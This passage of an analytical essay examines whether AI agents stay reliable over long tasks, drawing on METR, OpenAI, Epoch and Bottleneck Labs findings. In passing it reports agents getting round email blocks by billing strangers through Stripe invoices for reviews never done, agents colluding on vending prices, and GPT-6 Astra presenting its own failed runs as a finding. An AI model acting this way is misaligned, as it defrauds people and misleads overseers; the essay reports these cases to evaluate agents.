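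Noticing a problem did not lead to a full repair in any of the 95 runs. Agents usually tried again or changed the plan, but they kept the false belief that had caused the problem. An agent stuck in a loop would choose a different next action and then enter another loop.

Wang and colleagues also had Claude assess which safeguards could have detected each mistake and reached the part of the system it had affected. An independent judge that reads the evidence the agents ignored could have done both in 74% of the runs, a clear agreement at the start about the task and its limits in 67%, and checking beliefs against the outside world before acting on them in 43%. Saved checkpoints could have done both in only 1%, presumably because a checkpoint can't detect a mistake by itself.

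These shares are judgments about what might have worked. Wang and colleagues did not rerun the agents with the safeguards in place, and no person independently checked a sample of Claude's annotations. Their sample contains only failed runs, so it is good evidence about why those runs failed, but it can't show how often agents notice a mistake, go back and succeed.

### A million steps without an error

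*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, November 2025) reports a striking success for error handling. A team at the company Cognizant and the University of Texas at Austin used language models to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 1,048,575 moves (2²⁰ − 1). In earlier tests, the reasoning models of 2025 reliably solved the puzzle only up to five or six disks, which take at least 31 and 63 moves.

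The system, called MAKER, gave each move to a separate agent. Each agent received only the general strategy, the positions of the disks and the previous move, so a long history of earlier answers could not mislead it. It returned one move and the new positions. The agents ran on GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does not reason at length before answering.

Several agents worked on each move independently, and the system accepted an answer once it was three votes ahead of every other. If each agent is right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, the chance that the right answer wins by a margin of k votes is

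1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

The team also threw away any response that was unusually long or had the wrong format, because these were more often wrong. About one in a thousand of the shorter responses contained an error. At that rate, a single agent per move would have essentially no chance of completing a million moves. Requiring a lead of two votes would give about a 35% chance of a perfect run, and a lead of three about 99.9%. The system completed the puzzle without an error. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so in theory much longer tasks would need only slightly more votes per step.

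MAKER is strong evidence that the length of a run can depend more on how a system handles errors than on how good its model is. No single agent did more than a few seconds' work, and a weak model was enough. However, the team supplied the strategy and divided the task into steps in advance. Meyerson and colleagues also acknowledge that a short computer program could solve the puzzle. They chose it to test whether agents can carry out a plan rather than make one.

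Voting also depends on the agents making different mistakes. In two trial runs on 10,000 randomly chosen moves, GPT-4.1 mini never got the same move wrong twice. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, tried a similar method on a different puzzle, Checkers Jumping, in which two rows of pieces swap places. This puzzle takes far fewer moves, but some are much harder for the models. On a few moves, OpenAI's o4-mini was wrong more than half the time and kept giving the same wrong answer. Voting then makes errors more likely. If each agent has a 40% chance of being right and otherwise gives the same wrong answer, the right answer is the first to lead by three votes only 23% of the time.

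Even with voting, the one-step method with o4-mini solved the puzzle in 76% of runs with 11 pieces on each side (143 moves) but only 16% with 12 pieces (168 moves). A similar method had completed a million moves in a different puzzle. Pushkin and Abbé got further by having the model work out eight moves ahead whenever its first answers disagreed. This version solved the puzzle with 13 pieces on each side, although not every time. A wrong move often led to a contradiction a few moves later, and the model could then correct it. Splitting the task into single moves had removed the context the model needed to detect its mistakes.

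### Mistakes that recovery cannot repair

The checkpoint formulas assume that each new attempt has some chance of success. But METR's repeated runs of GPT-5 showed that some tasks are beyond an agent however often it tries. For such a task, the expected time to a correct result is infinite, with or without checkpoints. An agent with good recovery and no rule for giving up could set a runtime record by working on one of these tasks for a week without solving it.

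Restarting from a checkpoint may also fail to fix a wrong plan. Suppose a company asks an agent to cut its delivery costs, and in the first ten minutes the agent decides to close the busiest warehouse. Each later step might pass its own check, with the right addresses and correct sums. Going back a few hours would not help, because every checkpoint after that decision contains the same plan. Wang and colleagues found that in 56 of the 95 runs, the fault lay in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, so the agent would probably have repeated it. Returning the agent to its state just before the original mistake would have been enough in 35.

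Restoring a checkpoint does not undo actions outside the agent's own files. It does not unsend an email, and it would not have restored the old name of the renamed account in Wang and colleagues' example. It can also cause new damage, because an agent that goes back to a point before it paid a supplier may have no record of the payment and pay again. Conventional software prevents this by attaching the same reference number to a repeated request, so that the bank can ignore the duplicate. A language model writes the request anew each time, and if the wording changes, the bank may treat it as a second payment. An agent therefore needs a record of its outside actions that survives a restart, and ideally approval before any action that nobody can reverse.

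The software that handles errors can fail too. In 26 of 58 runs of one system that Wang and colleagues examined, the model provider's content filter stopped the agent in charge. In 25 of those, the scaffold then printed a "final answer" that no agent had written. Someone who saw only the output might have blamed the model.

Better models could also make much of this machinery unnecessary. Sinha and colleagues calculate that a model with 99% accuracy per step has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without an error, while one with 99.9% accuracy can complete about 693. They also tested how many additions a model could do in a single response with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 reached 2,176 and Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432, while DeepSeek-V3 could do no more than six without reasoning first. Splitting a task into small steps can even make a strong model perform worse. On the harder versions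 of Checkers Jumping, GPT-5.2 did better when Pushkin and Abbé let it complete as many moves at a time as it wanted than when they limited it to one.

People give better models longer jobs. If the error rate falls to a tenth and the jobs become ten times as long, the chance of an error-free run stays about the same. GPT-6 Astra is far stronger than the models of 2025. Zhao, Guo and colleagues still found it less reliable when it solved a chain of mathematics problems in one call than when it worked step by step, although the single call required much less input.

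Some parts of the scaffold may become unnecessary sooner than others. Claude's second proof of Fermat's Last Theorem did not need the platform built specially for the first, but the agents still relied on Lean to check the proof.

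## Whether long runs succeed when nothing checks the result automatically

The agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem could use Lean at any time during the eleven days to check whether a step was valid. Most long jobs have no such check. A marketing plan can look sound to the person who wrote it for months before poor sales show that it isn't.

If endurance is a general ability, an agent that stays on task through a long proof should do the same while running a shop. If endurance depends on automatic checkers, programs that accept or reject a result without human judgment, a long successful run mostly shows that the task was checkable.

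An automatic checker helps during a run by catching errors that would otherwise ruin the result and showing the agent what to redo. It also affects which runs become well known. Kevin Buzzard could confirm the Fermat proof by compiling it, but nobody could confirm an eleven-day market study that way. Checkable work would therefore be overrepresented among well-known long runs even if agents were equally good at all kinds of work.

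### Why training favors checkable work

Developers improve models partly through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program or a person marks each attempt, and training makes the model more likely to act as it did in the attempts with high marks. This requires a great many marks, and people produce them much more slowly than programs do. If a test suite takes one minute per attempt, a developer with a thousand machines can mark 100,000 attempts in 100 minutes. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, report that rating even a short philosophical critique took them about 5 to 15 minutes. At ten minutes each, 100,000 ratings would take one person nearly 17,000 hours, or more than eight years of full-time work.

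Human marks are also less consistent. If a marker gives the wrong verdict with probability ε, good work passes with probability 1 − ε and bad work passes with probability ε. Training relies on the difference between the two, which is

(1 − ε) − ε = 1 − 2ε

A test suite that is wrong 1% of the time leaves a difference of 0.98, while a reviewer who is wrong 30% of the time leaves 0.4. Random errors average out over enough attempts, but consistent ones do not. If reviewers tend to pass reports that sound confident, the model learns to sound confident. (Test suites can have consistent errors too, which is how models learn to cheat on them.)

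Delay is another obstacle. A new business strategy may take a year to succeed or fail, so a developer who trained a model on real businesses would get little feedback and would get it late. Newsroom America reports that reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics but is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction.

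AI progress has been uneven in roughly the way this would predict. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to verify. Cotra thought in March that agents had horizons of more than a hundred hours on certain extremely well-specified software tasks. At the time, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for a leading model on METR's own software tasks, which are less precisely specified. If both figures are roughly right, a more exact goal lets agents complete jobs several times larger.

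METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a similar contrast. Agents could recreate complex programs in a different programming language without seeing the source code, a task that would take people weeks. They were significantly weaker at challenges that required strategic judgment, stealth or anticipating an adversary. When an agent copies a program, the original defines exactly what the copy must do, but there is no equally exact definition of what it must do against an adversary.

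Checkability may still not fully explain why agents are so much stronger at some tasks than at others. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* searched METR's records of agent runs for task properties that would explain the difference, and found little or no support for any hypothesis it tested. Its author attributes this mostly to limits in the data and the analysis. METR designs its time-horizon tasks to be scored by a program, so those records can show little about how agents do on tasks that a program can't score.

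### Businesses that earned nothing

In two experiments, Bottleneck Labs gave agents real money and an open-ended goal. In the first, described in *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*, one agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had 24 hours to expand GutCheck, a simple iPhone app already on sale with 61 users. The agent had its own computer, an email address, $350 and unlimited tokens. Its prompt was "Grow this business as much as possible, now."

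After 24 hours the app had 66 users and no new revenue. The agent's balance had fallen by $99.50, which it had spent on a user-testing campaign to have fifty people try the app. It had set up the campaign to encourage the testers to pay for the app, so in effect it was paying people to become customers. The headline loss of $447 is larger, presumably because it includes the cost of running the model. In the last 12 hours the agent changed the price six times, and it finally made the app free to attract more installations.

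The agent did well at the part of the job closest to ordinary programming. It reviewed the app's finances and users, found parts of the code worth improving and made several legitimate changes. It then spent most of the day looking for a way to advertise. It could not post on Reddit or Product Hunt, and login errors kept it from buying advertisements from Apple or Meta. A service for issuing payment cards was also broken, and Bottleneck Labs admits it had not tested that service properly. These obstacles explain only some of the failure, since a person could have posted on Reddit without difficulty. The agent also lost three hours when its web browser used up the computer's memory, and the records contain no sign that it noticed the problem.

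The second experiment, described in Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), used seven models from different companies. Each agent got a computer, $300, a way to take payments and 72 hours, but no existing business. The prompt was "Make as much money as you can, starting now." Together the agents made 27,053 tool calls and sent 2,797 emails, which brought in 11 genuine visitors and no customers. The only revenue was $5 that an agent running on Grok 4.5 paid itself.

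An agent running on Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 set up a service that reviewed public software projects for a fee. It emailed free reports to the projects' owners until its email providers blocked it. The payment company Stripe sends an email with every invoice, so the agent then used invoices to get around the block. It billed strangers $49 to $599 each for 50 detailed reviews that they had not ordered and it had not carried out. The Grok agent had found the same workaround, and its $81 in invoices brought the total to $12,431. Bottleneck Labs stopped both runs and canceled the invoices.

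Nearly all the agents chose to sleep most of the time, and one, running on the model Muse, slept for more than 40 hours straight. If its run lasted the full 72 hours, it worked for less than 45% of them, yet someone could still truthfully announce the run as three days of unsupervised operation. Sleeping may have been reasonable, since an agent that has sent out offers has to wait for replies. An agent fixing a failing software test always has something to work on, and can use the test to check whether each change helped. But an agent that has spent two days selling an unknown service without finding a customer has learned very little about what to try next.

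These businesses had a clear measure of success, because profit is easy to count. But profit stayed at zero whatever the agents did, so they could not use it to tell which actions were any good. The agents found other numbers they could raise, such as users, emails sent and invoices issued.

This is fairly weak evidence about endurance in general. Each model ran only once, so luck or a single broken login could have decided any of the results. The prompts did not say what kind of business to run or what conduct was acceptable, whereas an owner would tell a hired manager more. Bottleneck Labs also did not give people the same $300 and three days, and many of them would probably have earned nothing either. The company has a commercial interest in attention because it is recruiting staff and building a mailing list, and a report of fake invoices attracts more readers than a report of an uneventful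 failure would. However, it did publish the full records of the seven runs.

### A simulated year of selling snacks

Vending-Bench, from the AI safety testing company Andon Labs, is a more controlled test. An agent runs a simulated vending machine, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Each decision is easy, so the difficulty is in continuing to make sensible ones over a long run.

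In the first version, published in 2025, the best models made a profit in most runs, but every model failed in some. Agents misread delivery dates, forgot what they had ordered, or became absorbed in an irrelevant problem, and they rarely recovered. These failures had no clear connection to when the context window filled up, so a shortage of memory probably did not cause them. The agents of early 2025 could do every part of the job, but not reliably over a long run.

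The second version is harder. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the agent runs the business for a simulated year, over many millions of tokens, and must deal with suppliers who act against its interests. The main score is the average of five runs. *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, August 2026) reported on a variant in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing machines and could email one another under pseudonyms. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. That figure may not be comparable with scores from models running a machine alone, because competitors affect one another's sales.

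An agent that still has a working business after a simulated year has kept track of stock, prices and suppliers without a program approving each decision. This is evidence that an agent can work for a long time without an automatic check at every step, and it is better evidence than a single announced run because the score averages several attempts.

However, the simulation gives the agent much more help than a real market does. Sales respond to a price change within simulated days, and customers come to the machine without the agent having to find them. GPT-5.6 Sol could compete in this market, but the same model gained only five users for GutCheck, whose potential customers had never heard of it. Developers could also run a simulation like this thousands of times to train a model, which they cannot do with a real shop. (A simulated year is also not a year of runtime, since the simulation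 can skip the hours in which nothing happens.)

The final balance also doesn't show how the agent earned the money. The competing models began coordinating their prices once they learned their machines were on the same busy street. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it. A real business that agreed on minimum prices with its competitors could face prosecution, but the benchmark counts the extra income like any other. Someone would have to read the records to tell whether a high score came from good management.

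### Tasks that need judgment

METR has added tasks whose results people must judge. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model completed some that no public model had before. On a separate, open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information mattered most. Someone who writes a test suite for a software task has already made those choices for the agent.

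In one of the tests that Kinniment and colleagues published in November, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's staff scored the designs. The work requires deciding what is worth measuring, and a bad evaluation can look convincing until somebody tries to use it. METR describes newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" on this task, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that none of the designs was good enough for METR to use, so the bar is presumably somewhat below usable quality.

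In another of the November tests, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The dataset by Cooper and colleagues shows what such a test involves. It contains short statements of a position, critiques of each, and ratings of the critiques by people with experience of such debates. Nobody knows whether most of the positions are true, but Cooper and colleagues argue that people can agree fairly well on whether a particular objection is any good. METR (2026) had used a dataset of this kind in September to test Claude Mythos 5.1.

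One example is an argument intended to refute the principle that facts alone can't establish a moral duty. Its first premise is that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and its second is that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. It concludes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. A critic objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". This objection sounds right but fails, because the premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes. Three raters scored the objection's strength at 0, 0 and 0.1 out of 1, while Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. A better critique locates the moral claim in the second premise, because Aunt Dahlia's beliefs include beliefs about what people ought to do, and the premise says they are all true. All three raters gave that critique full marks for strength.

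A model's score depends on how far its ratings are from a person's. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) describes a version of the test with 763 human-written critiques, in which half the penalty usually comes from the overall rating and the rest from qualities such as strength, correctness and clarity. In the original dataset, Emery Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques, and most of the other raters rated far fewer. A model therefore loses points for disagreeing with Cooper even when the model is right. The raters did give similar ratings on the published examples. For instance, four people gave a critique of a voting system overall scores between 0.27 and 0.35.

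Rating a short critique takes a person 5 to 15 minutes, while public models have horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's checkable tasks, so a lack of endurance can't explain the models' difficulty with philosophical arguments. They seem to be weaker at this kind of judgment from the start, and a long job without a checker requires many such judgments. Cooper and colleagues also found that letting models reason before answering did not typically improve their ratings. Their tests used models from 2025, and newer ones may benefit more. But if extra reasoning doesn't improve a ten-minute judgment, an agent may not judge any better after spending another day on it.

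### How progress can stay hidden

People who see endurance as a general ability can reply that models are getting better at these tasks too. On METR's evaluation-design task, models went from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year. Cooper and colleagues found that generally more capable models were better at rating arguments, although nobody had trained them specifically for that dataset. Skills that models learn on checkable work may therefore carry over to these tasks to some extent.

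*Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* argues that models can improve at a hard-to-verify task long before their work looks useful to anyone. Suppose a useful evaluation needs five things to be right, including its question, difficulty and protection against cheating, and a model gets each right independently with probability p. The chance that the whole design is useful is then p⁵.

| Chance of getting each part right | Chance that the design is useful |
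|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 60% | 8% |
| 70% | 17% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 90% | 59% |

A researcher who looked at five designs from each of the first two models would probably find none useful, even though the second model was better at every part. Two further improvements of the same size would make a third of the designs useful. METR could not use any of the designs, but this is therefore compatible with steady progress.

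The argument can't show that such progress is happening, because a model that had stopped improving at 50% would also produce almost nothing useful. The change in METR's ratings is better evidence, but it covers one year and one kind of task. Matt Putz, a METR researcher, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. He told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify", as Faisal reports.

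### An experiment that could decide the question

Researchers could test whether agents need an automatic checker during long runs by giving them the same thirty-hour programming jobs with and without access to the tests, then running hidden tests on both sets of results. If agents did nearly as well without access, they would not need a checker during the run. But the experiment could not show what happens in other fields, because the agents would have learned to program from work that software had graded.

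A more decisive experiment would use fields where automatic marking has never been practical, such as planning a museum exhibition or advising a charity on where to expand. Agents and professionals would do some jobs that take a person ten minutes and others that take forty hours. Experts would then decide whether a client should accept each piece of work, without knowing who had produced it.

The short jobs are necessary because agents may already be worse than professionals at those. Suppose experts accept 80% of the professionals' short pieces and 60% of the agents', so agents do three-quarters as well. Suppose experts also accept 60% of the professionals' long pieces. If agents are weaker at judgment but have general endurance, they should again do about three-quarters as well, so experts should accept about 45% of their long pieces. If experts accepted only 10%, something about the length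 of the jobs would be making the agents fail.

With fifty long jobs, a result of 45% would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish it from 10%. The professionals would need 2,000 hours to do those jobs, and the experts would also have to be paid to read the results.

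## Whether results on long test tasks carry over to real work

Companies already give agents long jobs, and some record when a person steps in. These records cover real work, but they are harder to interpret than test results because people choose which jobs to hand over and when to interrupt.

### How often people step in

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* found that Claude Code typically worked for about 45 seconds at a time, but that its longest stretches of work grew quickly. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes.

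That rise was smooth, but if better models had caused all of it, it should have jumped each time Anthropic released a new model. Part of the rise probably came from users learning to trust the agent and giving it larger jobs. Experienced users turn on automatic approval more often than new users do, but they also interrupt the agent more often, so trust doesn't always mean fewer interruptions.

Suppose a user interrupts an agent once every two hours on average to correct an error, and six times an hour to look at the work or change the request. The average time between interruptions is 60/6.5, or about 9 minutes. A new model that made a tenth as many errors would raise it only to about 10 minutes. If the user kept the old model but stopped it half as often to look at the work or change the request, it would rise to about 17 minutes.

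Agents also work longer without correction when one person runs several at once, because nobody can watch them all closely. This happens whether or not each agent is reliable enough to be left alone. *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports that more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers averaged daily peaks of at least four agents running at once.

Companies can also limit how long an agent works unsupervised. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) cites a finding by Pan and colleagues (2025) that agents in commercial use typically take at most ten steps before a person must intervene. If a bank requires a clerk to approve every refund, for example, its agent's runs will be short however good the agent is.

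Anthropic's figures for its own staff are better evidence of ability because they include the success rate. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Staff might have intervened less because they were paying less attention, but that probably would not have raised the success rate.

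### The work OpenAI's researchers hand over

In September and November 2026, OpenAI published two reports titled *Research acceleration* on how its own researchers use agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results of the November report. In October, agents working without human intervention completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

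Success rates varied widely with the kind of work. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded without help at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs for problems, but at only 25% of jobs writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs a finished model for its users. Monitoring a training run can keep an agent busy for days, but much of it consists of short, similar checks, like those of the valve program at the water company.

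The human times in OpenAI's September report were estimates, as no one timed people on these tasks. An AI classifier judged from agents' sessions whether each task had succeeded, and the analysis left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. This could make agents look better than they are, since a researcher who gets a muddled answer and gives up may leave no clear outcome. For example, if 46 of 100 tasks with clear outcomes succeeded, and only a quarter of another 50 with uncertain outcomes did, the success rate across all 150 would be 39% rather than 46%. The November comparison used an updated method, so it may not have the same weaknesses.

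Counting only unaided successes can make agents look worse than they would on a test like METR's, where nobody interrupts. In the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention. Some of those agents would have failed without help, but others may have been doing fine when a researcher asked for a small change, and would have succeeded on a test like METR's.

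OpenAI warned in November that the increase might reflect changes in what researchers delegate as well as better agents. Suppose a team delegates only monitoring and serving code, and its agents always succeed at the rates above. If monitoring grows from 10% to 40% of the jobs, the overall success rate rises from 30% to 47%, even though the agents have not improved. OpenAI's September report did find a notable increase in the use of agents for monitoring runs.

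People may also give better agents harder jobs, which would hide some of the improvement. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found that the share of individual users of OpenAI's Codex who submitted at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold during the first half of 2026. Grouping tasks by how long they would take a person removes only part of this effect, because a researcher who once delegated only three-hour jobs with exact instructions might now delegate vague three-hour jobs too. The two biases work in opposite directions, and OpenAI's published figures don't show which is larger.

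The same reports show that runtime is a poor measure of success. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting a workday as eight hours. By October, The Rundown AI reports, the average was 5.7 per researcher. This 84% increase came from researchers running more agents for longer, not from an equal gain in the agents' reliability.

### Naam's comparison with the benchmark trend

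The writer Ramez Naam (2026) uses these internal figures in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that the best-known charts of AI progress are misleading. In his comparison, the 80% horizon extrapolated from benchmarks is 33 times as long as the estimate for work inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the estimate for Google.

Naam uses a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate the time horizon METR would measure, because models with higher scores generally have longer horizons. This provides a figure for models that METR's tasks can't measure reliably, but the estimate may go well beyond the data. The ratios of 33 and 41 each compare a company's results on real work with the benchmark estimate for that company's own model.

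The other side consists of success rates on real tasks of different estimated lengths. OpenAI's rates come from its November report, and Google's come from the Gemini 4 Argon model card, which describes the model and its tests.

Naam also compares the internal results with the most capable model of any company on September 1, 2026, which has an estimated 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, so the internal horizons must be about 12 and 9 minutes. METR's similar figure of up to 27 hours, published in November, is a 50% horizon, and the resemblance is a coincidence. The ratio of 133 is four times the ratio of 33 mainly because the two use different models' benchmark results. The smaller ratio is the better guide to how test results carry over to work because it doesn't compare one company's best model with another company's daily use.

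A horizon of 12 minutes is consistent with 46% success on tasks of two to four hours. Fitting METR's curve to OpenAI's two success rates for October, with the shorter tasks taken as 2.8 hours long and the longer ones as 5.7 hours, gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. Agents inside OpenAI completed many long tasks but were seldom dependable, even on short ones.

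### Replies to the comparison

One of the three replies Naam records is that the Epoch Capabilities Index may not be the right starting point, since a score that combines many benchmarks may not convert neatly into hours. This is a fair criticism of the 26.7-hour figure, but it weakens the ratio of 33 less. If OpenAI's internal horizon is about 12 minutes, that ratio implies a matched benchmark estimate of about 6.6 hours. METR's latest results, which don't use the index, imply an 80% horizon of roughly four and a half to seven hours, which leaves a similar gap.

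Another reply is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, whose data Naam used. Anthropic has not published comparable success rates. According to The Rundown AI, the company estimates that the share of its AI research and development led by Claude rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. But "leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and the ratings came partly from Claude. A large lead for Anthropic could explain why the September frontier was so far above OpenAI's internal results, but not the ratio of 33, which compares OpenAI's work with OpenAI's own model. Public models also showed no such lead in October, when Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, listed Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra as tied for first on the index.

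The third reply, that some delegated tasks are impossible, could explain much more. A researcher may ask an agent to make a wrong idea work, or to repair a machine the agent can't access. A skilled person would fail at these tasks too. METR tries to keep such tasks out of its suite, but nobody screens them out of ordinary work.

If a share u of tasks is impossible, an agent must succeed on 0.8/(1 − u) of the others to reach 80% overall. When u is 15%, that is 94%. The table shows how much impossible tasks would shorten the measured horizons of an agent with a slope of 0.6 in METR's formula, close to GPT-5's, if they were equally common at every length.

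| Share of tasks that are impossible | 50% horizon becomes shorter by a factor of | 80% horizon becomes shorter by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| 10% | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| 15% | 1.5 | 5 |
| 19% | 1.7 | 32 |
| 20% or more | 1.8 or more | No 80% horizon exists |

If nearly a fifth of tasks were impossible, that alone would produce almost all of Naam's gap for OpenAI, even if the agent were as good at work as at tests. I would not assume the share is that high.

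Nobody has measured how well results on long test tasks carry over to real work. An 80% horizon is very sensitive to failures unrelated to task length, so it is much safer to compare 50% horizons, the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time. Agents inside OpenAI had a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours in October, compared with up to 27 hours on METR's checkable tasks a month later. Impossible tasks could not easily explain this roughly twelvefold gap.

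### Work that passes the tests but not the review

An agent can also pass every test without producing work that the task's owner would accept. In *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from two large open-source software projects. The agent's code passed the projects' tests on 38% of the tasks, but none of the code that METR reviewed was ready to use. It lacked tests or documentation, or was badly written. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix the code that had passed, about a third of the time an experienced developer would need to do the whole task.

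METR repeated the comparison on a larger scale in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). SWE-bench is a widely used set of repairs to open-source software, scored by automated tests. METR asked maintainers of some of these projects to review the agents' solutions as they would any contribution. They would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for maintainers sometimes rejecting good human work.

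The agents in the study dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had only one attempt. Human contributors can revise their code after a reviewer comments on it and submit it again, and an agent could often do the same. The study therefore shows that a test score overstates how much work is ready to use, but it doesn't show that agents can't meet the maintainers' standards.

In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks drawn from its staff's regular work, including designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements for a human employee's work. They stress that the models are not 65% of the way to automating the jobs, because every output would have needed revision or been sent back to its author.

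One failure shows why a reviewer was necessary. GPT-6 Astra was asked to run a small pilot experiment on other AI models. It set their token limits too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. A program that checked only whether the experiment had run and produced results would have passed this work.

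The result was the same for newer models in November. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees, although two of them led Epoch's capabilities index. But the choice of tasks makes this result more likely. Before publishing the October results, Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try, and the staff now partly automate that step. If Epoch keeps removing the tasks that models can do, no model will ever pass, no matter how much of the work agents take over.

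### Paid projects that freelancers had finished

The Remote Labor Index avoids several of these problems. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) built it from 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project had taken the freelancer 11.5 hours. An agent gets the client's brief and files, and evaluators judge whether its work is at least as good as the freelancer's. Every project is known to be possible because a freelancer completed it, and researchers can give each new model the same projects.

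When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent succeeded at 2.5% of the projects. Of the failed projects, 45.6% were of poor quality and 35.7% were incomplete. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, roughly double the score of about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, leading models of an earlier generation.

METR's formula can roughly convert these scores into time horizons. With a slope of 0.6 and every project treated as an 11.5-hour task, a score of 2.5% corresponds to a 50% horizon of about 10 minutes, and 41.3% to about 7.7 hours. In the autumn of 2025, leading models had horizons of about two hours on METR's tasks, twelve times as long as on these projects. A year later, their horizons on METR's tasks were about 27 hours, three and a half times as long. The projects vary so much that length may predict success poorly, and the 10-minute estimate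 is especially uncertain because 2.5% is far from 50%. Still, a rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in thirteen months is hard to reconcile with the view that progress on tests hardly carries over to paid work.

The index does not cover everything a freelancer does, because its briefs are complete. Freelancers often have to find out what the client wants, and the client may change their mind halfway through. Epoch's tasks are closer to an employee's job in this respect, because agents had to gather context themselves.

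### A gap in level, and perhaps in growth

In all of these comparisons, agents do worse at real work than their results on checkable tests would suggest. The size of the gap depends heavily on the measure, ranging from a factor of about 3.5 on freelance projects to a factor of 33 at 80% success inside OpenAI.

It is less clear whether the gap is also growing. Naam argues that it is, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolating METR's chart would suggest. Fitting METR's curve to OpenAI's success rates for March and October supports Naam's argument for the 80% horizon, but less strongly for the 50% horizon.

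| Inside OpenAI | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, compared with the 3.6 months METR reports, while the 80% horizon barely changed. Each curve is fitted to only two points, and the 80% horizons are far shorter than any task in the table, so those horizons could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

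Success rates grew about as fast as METR's trend predicts. At 3.6 months per doubling, the time horizon doubles nearly twice in seven months. If each doubling adds 0.6 to the log-odds of success, the success rate should have risen from 23% to 49% on the shorter tasks and from 13% to 32% on the longer ones. It rose to 46% and 35%. For tasks of several hours, these data show no clear gap between growth on test tasks and growth in real work, though there could be a hidden gap if researchers were choosing easier work for their agents.

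The length of tasks that agents can complete has grown slowly when they must succeed four times out of five. One explanation is that some failures have little to do with a task's length, such as those caused by missing context, a misunderstood request or an impossible goal. A better model can finish longer tasks and still fail for these reasons as often as before. A company that wants to stop supervising its agents would care more about these failures than about growth in task length, because it can't predict which short jobs will fail.

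OpenAI could test this explanation by publishing success rates for very short tasks. If agents fail 15% of the tasks that take a person two minutes, and that rate persists through several new models, length is not causing those failures. Skilled people could try a random sample of the failed tasks to show how many were impossible.

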